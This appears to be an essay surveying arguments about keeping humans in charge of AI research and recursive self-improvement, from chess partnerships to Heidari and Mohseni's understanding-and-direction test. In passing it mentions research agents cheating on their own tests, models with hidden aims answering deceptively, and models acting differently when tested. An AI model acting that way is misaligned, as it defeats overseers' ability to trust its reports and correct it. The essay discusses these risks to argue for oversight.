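People and computers have already worked as partners in chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer, and organisers later held "freestyle" tournaments that any combination of people and machines could enter. Two amateurs using three ordinary computers won one of these in 2005, beating teams that included grandmasters. They were weaker players than some of their opponents, but they were very good at deciding which positions their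 computers should examine more deeply.

Chess programs have improved so much that a person who overrules a leading one today is usually making a mistake, although earlier evidence seemed to prove that people would always have something to add. If a person overrules a program on ten moves, and the program was right on seven of them while the person is right on five, the team makes two more mistakes than the program would have made alone. The same arithmetic applies to any partnership between a person and a program.

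The human-computer chess teams are a fair precedent for choosing experiments when there is a clear score. They suggest that a partnership can work best for some years and then stop doing so, and that the people in it may not notice the change.

Chess tells us less about the rest of the human role. It has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so anyone can test whether a program is better by playing enough games. In research, someone also has to decide which problems are worth working on, and that may be the most important decision. Research agents have cheated on their own tests, whereas a chess program has no way to change the rules or influence the referee. A badly chosen successor could also do lasting damage, while a lost game does little harm. So chess shows how the ability claim can fail on a well-defined task, but it has little bearing on trust or entitlement.

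### Salvaggio's criticism of the "self"

The strongest reason to expect human judgment to remain better than that of models is that models may not acquire such judgment from more data and compute. Favaro and Clark accept that models could need a new idea to acquire it, such as a replacement for the Transformer. Salvaggio suggests why current methods might fall short.

Much of the recent improvement in AI models' coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which developers reward a model for answers that a program can check. This makes models better at work with checkable answers, but Salvaggio argues that it does not show that they are improving at the other things self-improvement would require.

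Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. It is a set of loops rather than a single thing that examines itself and gets better. In each loop, developers have replaced a particular human judgment with an automatic signal, and the result depends on how good each replacement is. A closed loop that receives nothing new can degrade into noise, like the feedback from a microphone placed too close to its own speaker. Agents are especially prone to this because many are copies of one model, with the same training and similar ideas.

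This criticism is a useful correction to the image of a mind that redesigns itself, but a process can be recursive even if no single part improves itself. That would happen if a company's agents, tests and computers together produced a better model, and that model sped up the next round. The loops are also not completely closed, because experiments bring in new information. Developers can add variety too, as Cai and colleagues did when they restarted agents with an empty history. Salvaggio accepts that providing enough variety is possible, so the lack of variety is more a hard engineering problem than a permanent limit.

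### Why a system cannot certify itself

The trust claim doesn't depend on the models being weak at research. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim. They ask it, and it says it has none. An honest model and a deceptive one are equally likely to say this, so the chance is still 10%. A cleverer model could answer more convincingly, but its answer would be no better as evidence.

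A model can still provide evidence that people do not have to take on trust, such as a proof that a separate program checks or an experiment that someone else can repeat. The check must be independent of the model, but humans do not have to do all of it. Another AI system could do part of the work if people have some other reason to rely on it.

Conitzer argues on similar grounds that fully automated alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms. If people build an AI system to take over the work of making AI safe, building that system is the last alignment work they do. If its aims are wrong when they hand over, they will have no later chance to correct it. Conitzer's one possible exception is a system that could simulate people faithfully enough to consult them, which nobody can build at present. Favaro and Clark describe how the error might grow, with the rare misbehaviour in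 today's models becoming more frequent and less understood as each model builds the next.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that uncertainty about alignment means companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

This claim rests on uncertainty, so better evidence could overturn it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed tying progress to such evidence. According to Kaplan, companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn tasks such as writing code, so a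 company could make a model much better at research without approaching the limit.

It's also unclear what evidence would be enough. At an event run by the nonprofit FAR.AI in October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that set out to list the conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The rest produced a long one, ranging from fixing security flaws in computer systems to ensuring the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they disagreed because they were imagining very different outcomes.

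The trust claim also supports a narrower human role than it seems to. Conitzer gives the example of a judge who must decide on bail after an opaque program has labelled someone "high-risk". If the judge never goes against the label, the judge's review provides no protection. The same applies to people who approve research they can't follow.

### Co-improvement

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (December 2025), Meta researchers Weston and Foerster propose that developers build AI that is good at doing research with people, rather than aim for AI that improves itself. The two would work together on tasks from choosing problems to analysing errors. People would improve the AI and, with its help, their own understanding.

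Weston and Foerster give three main reasons for keeping people involved in AI research. They expect collaboration to produce major new methods faster, because people and AI systems are good at different things. They think people can follow and steer the work more easily when they take part in every step. They also worry that an autonomous system might pursue a goal that leaves out what people need. Models became good at coding because developers worked hard on it, so Weston and Foerster propose creating benchmarks and training data for research collaboration too.

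Later evidence partly supports them. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, papers improved most when a person stepped in at six important decisions. But when people have set up a problem with a clear score, agents have done extremely well running the experiments without a human partner.

The main objection is that the partnership may be unstable. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects. At some point the human partner will slow the work down, and their argument from speed will become a reason to drop that partner. That would leave only the arguments about safety and human needs, which a company under pressure from a faster rival has an incentive to discount.

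Co-improvement could delay that point, since people who learn from their AI partners will stay useful for longer. It could also make people's part of the work quicker, so that keeping them involved slows research less. It can't remove the conflict, though, because people learn much more slowly than models have been improving. Past that point, the partnership would survive only if companies agreed to keep it or governments required it.

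### A case for human science when AI is better at it

Heidari and Mohseni defend the human role without relying on human ability. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, but they assume nothing about whether it shares human aims. If people should still lead research under these conditions, improvements in AI can't make the argument obsolete.

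In one thought experiment, an oracle answers any question correctly but never explains why. It could supply a vaccine against a new virus, and people would be right to use the vaccine. But nobody would know why it worked, or be able to continue the work if the oracle disappeared. Someone would also have to decide what to ask the oracle.

For Heidari and Mohseni, science aims for durable, collective human understanding that serves human ends, as well as correct answers. A community understands a result if its members can explain it, challenge it and keep the skills to do both without depending on a particular AI system. No one person has to grasp everything. Heidari and Mohseni value this understanding for its own sake, because people need it to notice and correct failures, including those of AI, and because a society can't really decide together what to do if it doesn't understand what it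 is doing.

From this they derive a test with two parts, and a use of AI must pass both:

- **Human understanding.** Researchers may hand a task to AI only if their field could still explain the results, argue for them and dispute them without its help, and would not lose the skills this takes.
- **Human direction.** Accountable people decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends. Public institutions and affected communities have authority over goals, priorities and uses, while researchers answer for hypotheses, methods and interpretations.

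The test allows a lot of automation. AI can do most of the checking that a result reproduces, as long as the researchers understand the result. It can also suggest thousands of research questions, but a named researcher must take responsibility for the question they pursue, give reasons for it and be free to reject the AI's suggestions. Heidari and Mohseni ask for a named person because nobody can observe whether someone truly chose an option that an AI had ranked first.

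Their own paper is an example. Heidari reports that she adopted Claude's suggested wording for the two-part test with minor changes. The thesis and the original recommendations were hers. Under the test, the two of them must be able to defend the argument without Claude.

### Verified and understood findings

AI may produce correct results faster than people can absorb them, so Heidari and Mohseni distinguish verified findings from understood ones. A finding is verified once it has passed a check that the community accepts, such as replication or a formal proof. It is understood once people can also explain, defend and contest it. Many of the proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026 were verified but not yet understood, because they had passed a proof checker before anyone could explain them.

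People may use verified findings straight away, under four rules. Authors must say whether anyone can explain why the result holds. They must also say when their own argument depends on a result nobody can explain. Funders must pay for work to explain such results. Researchers must first try to explain the results whose failure would be harmful or hard to reverse, or on which many other findings depend.

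### The cost of insisting on understanding

If AI could cure a disease years sooner, insisting on human-led research would lead to avoidable deaths. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their rules govern which findings count as understood, and do not stop anyone from using a treatment. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full explanation of how it works, and still use lithium without one. They could likewise give patients a treatment developed by AI once trials had shown that it worked, while researchers looked for the explanation.

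They add that using something nobody understands also has drawbacks, because people are less able to foresee and correct the consequences. In the extreme case, human survival could depend on being able to repair or replace the systems people rely on.

In real emergencies, they allow research to skip the work of understanding, though people still decide what the research is for. They allow this only if the stakes are exceptional, the affected people or their representatives decide democratically, researchers disclose what they skipped, and the results get priority for later study.

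Heidari and Mohseni admit that explaining a treatment that already works still has a cost, because that money can't be spent on finding new ones. They don't say how long a delay would be too long, and it is hard to see how a general principle could. The entitlement claim is most open to a moral challenge on this point.

### An AI that knows what people value

Another objection is that an AI with perfect knowledge of human values could choose research questions on people's behalf. It might even choose more fairly, since scientists and funders now choose most questions with little input from the people affected.

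Heidari and Mohseni accept the premise and welcome AI that gathers people's preferences and suggests an agenda. But they argue that people partly form their values by deliberating, so an AI can't just collect a finished list of those values. Even if an AI could predict an election with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because an election's authority comes from citizens taking part.

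The analogy works best where people deliberate. When a small committee sets priorities in private, its decision has little democratic authority to lose. Heidari and Mohseni treat this as a reason to include more people. That is a fair answer, but it means they are defending a better version of human direction than the one that mostly exists.

They also address two related objections. The first is that people already rely on experts they can't check. But a human expert understands the work and can answer for it, whereas there may be nobody who understands an AI system's output and can answer for it. The second is that people have lost skills to machines before. In those cases, though, other people, such as toolmakers and specialists, usually kept the knowledge. When mathematicians used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem in the 1970s, people had devised the strategy and understood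 the program, but an AI-written proof may come with no strategy that anyone understands.

### Whether the argument reaches AI companies

Heidari and Mohseni address researchers, universities, journals and funders. They say that the norms of science do not bind AI companies in the same way, though people can still judge companies by them. A company does well by this standard if it publishes its results openly and pays for outsiders to study them, and badly if it releases results faster than anyone can examine them.

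Heidari and Mohseni's three reasons for valuing understanding don't apply equally to a company building a product. Such a company has little commercial reason to value understanding for its own sake, but it has a very strong reason to want people who can notice and correct failures, because an undetected flaw in one model may affect the next. Under Heidari and Mohseni's rule on priorities, the methods that produce a successor should be among the first things people try to understand.

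Their reply about medicine is harder to apply to AI. A drug works the same way in a trial as in a hospital, so a good trial can justify using it before anyone can explain how it works. An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently outside the test, and, unlike a drug, it can help design its successor. Verification without understanding is therefore weaker support for releasing a model than for using a drug, and weaker still for letting the model build its successor.

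The argument about deciding together applies to companies, but it doesn't necessarily favour the people who now make the decisions. Executives could personally approve every step and still fail the test of human direction, because the communities affected by the research would not control its goals. OpenAI has accepted part of this point. In a statement that Narayanan quotes, it says that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, and that whether to proceed must depend partly on "informed democratic choices".

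Enforcement is the largest gap. A scientist who ignores a field's norms may lose grants or publications, but a company may get a better model sooner by ignoring them. The emergency exception would be especially easy to abuse, since any company in a race could call its rival's progress an emergency. Heidari and Mohseni's conditions don't allow this, because affected people or their representatives must make that decision, but journals and funders can't hold a company to those conditions. A government could enforce them by making them a legal requirement for letting a model work on its successor.
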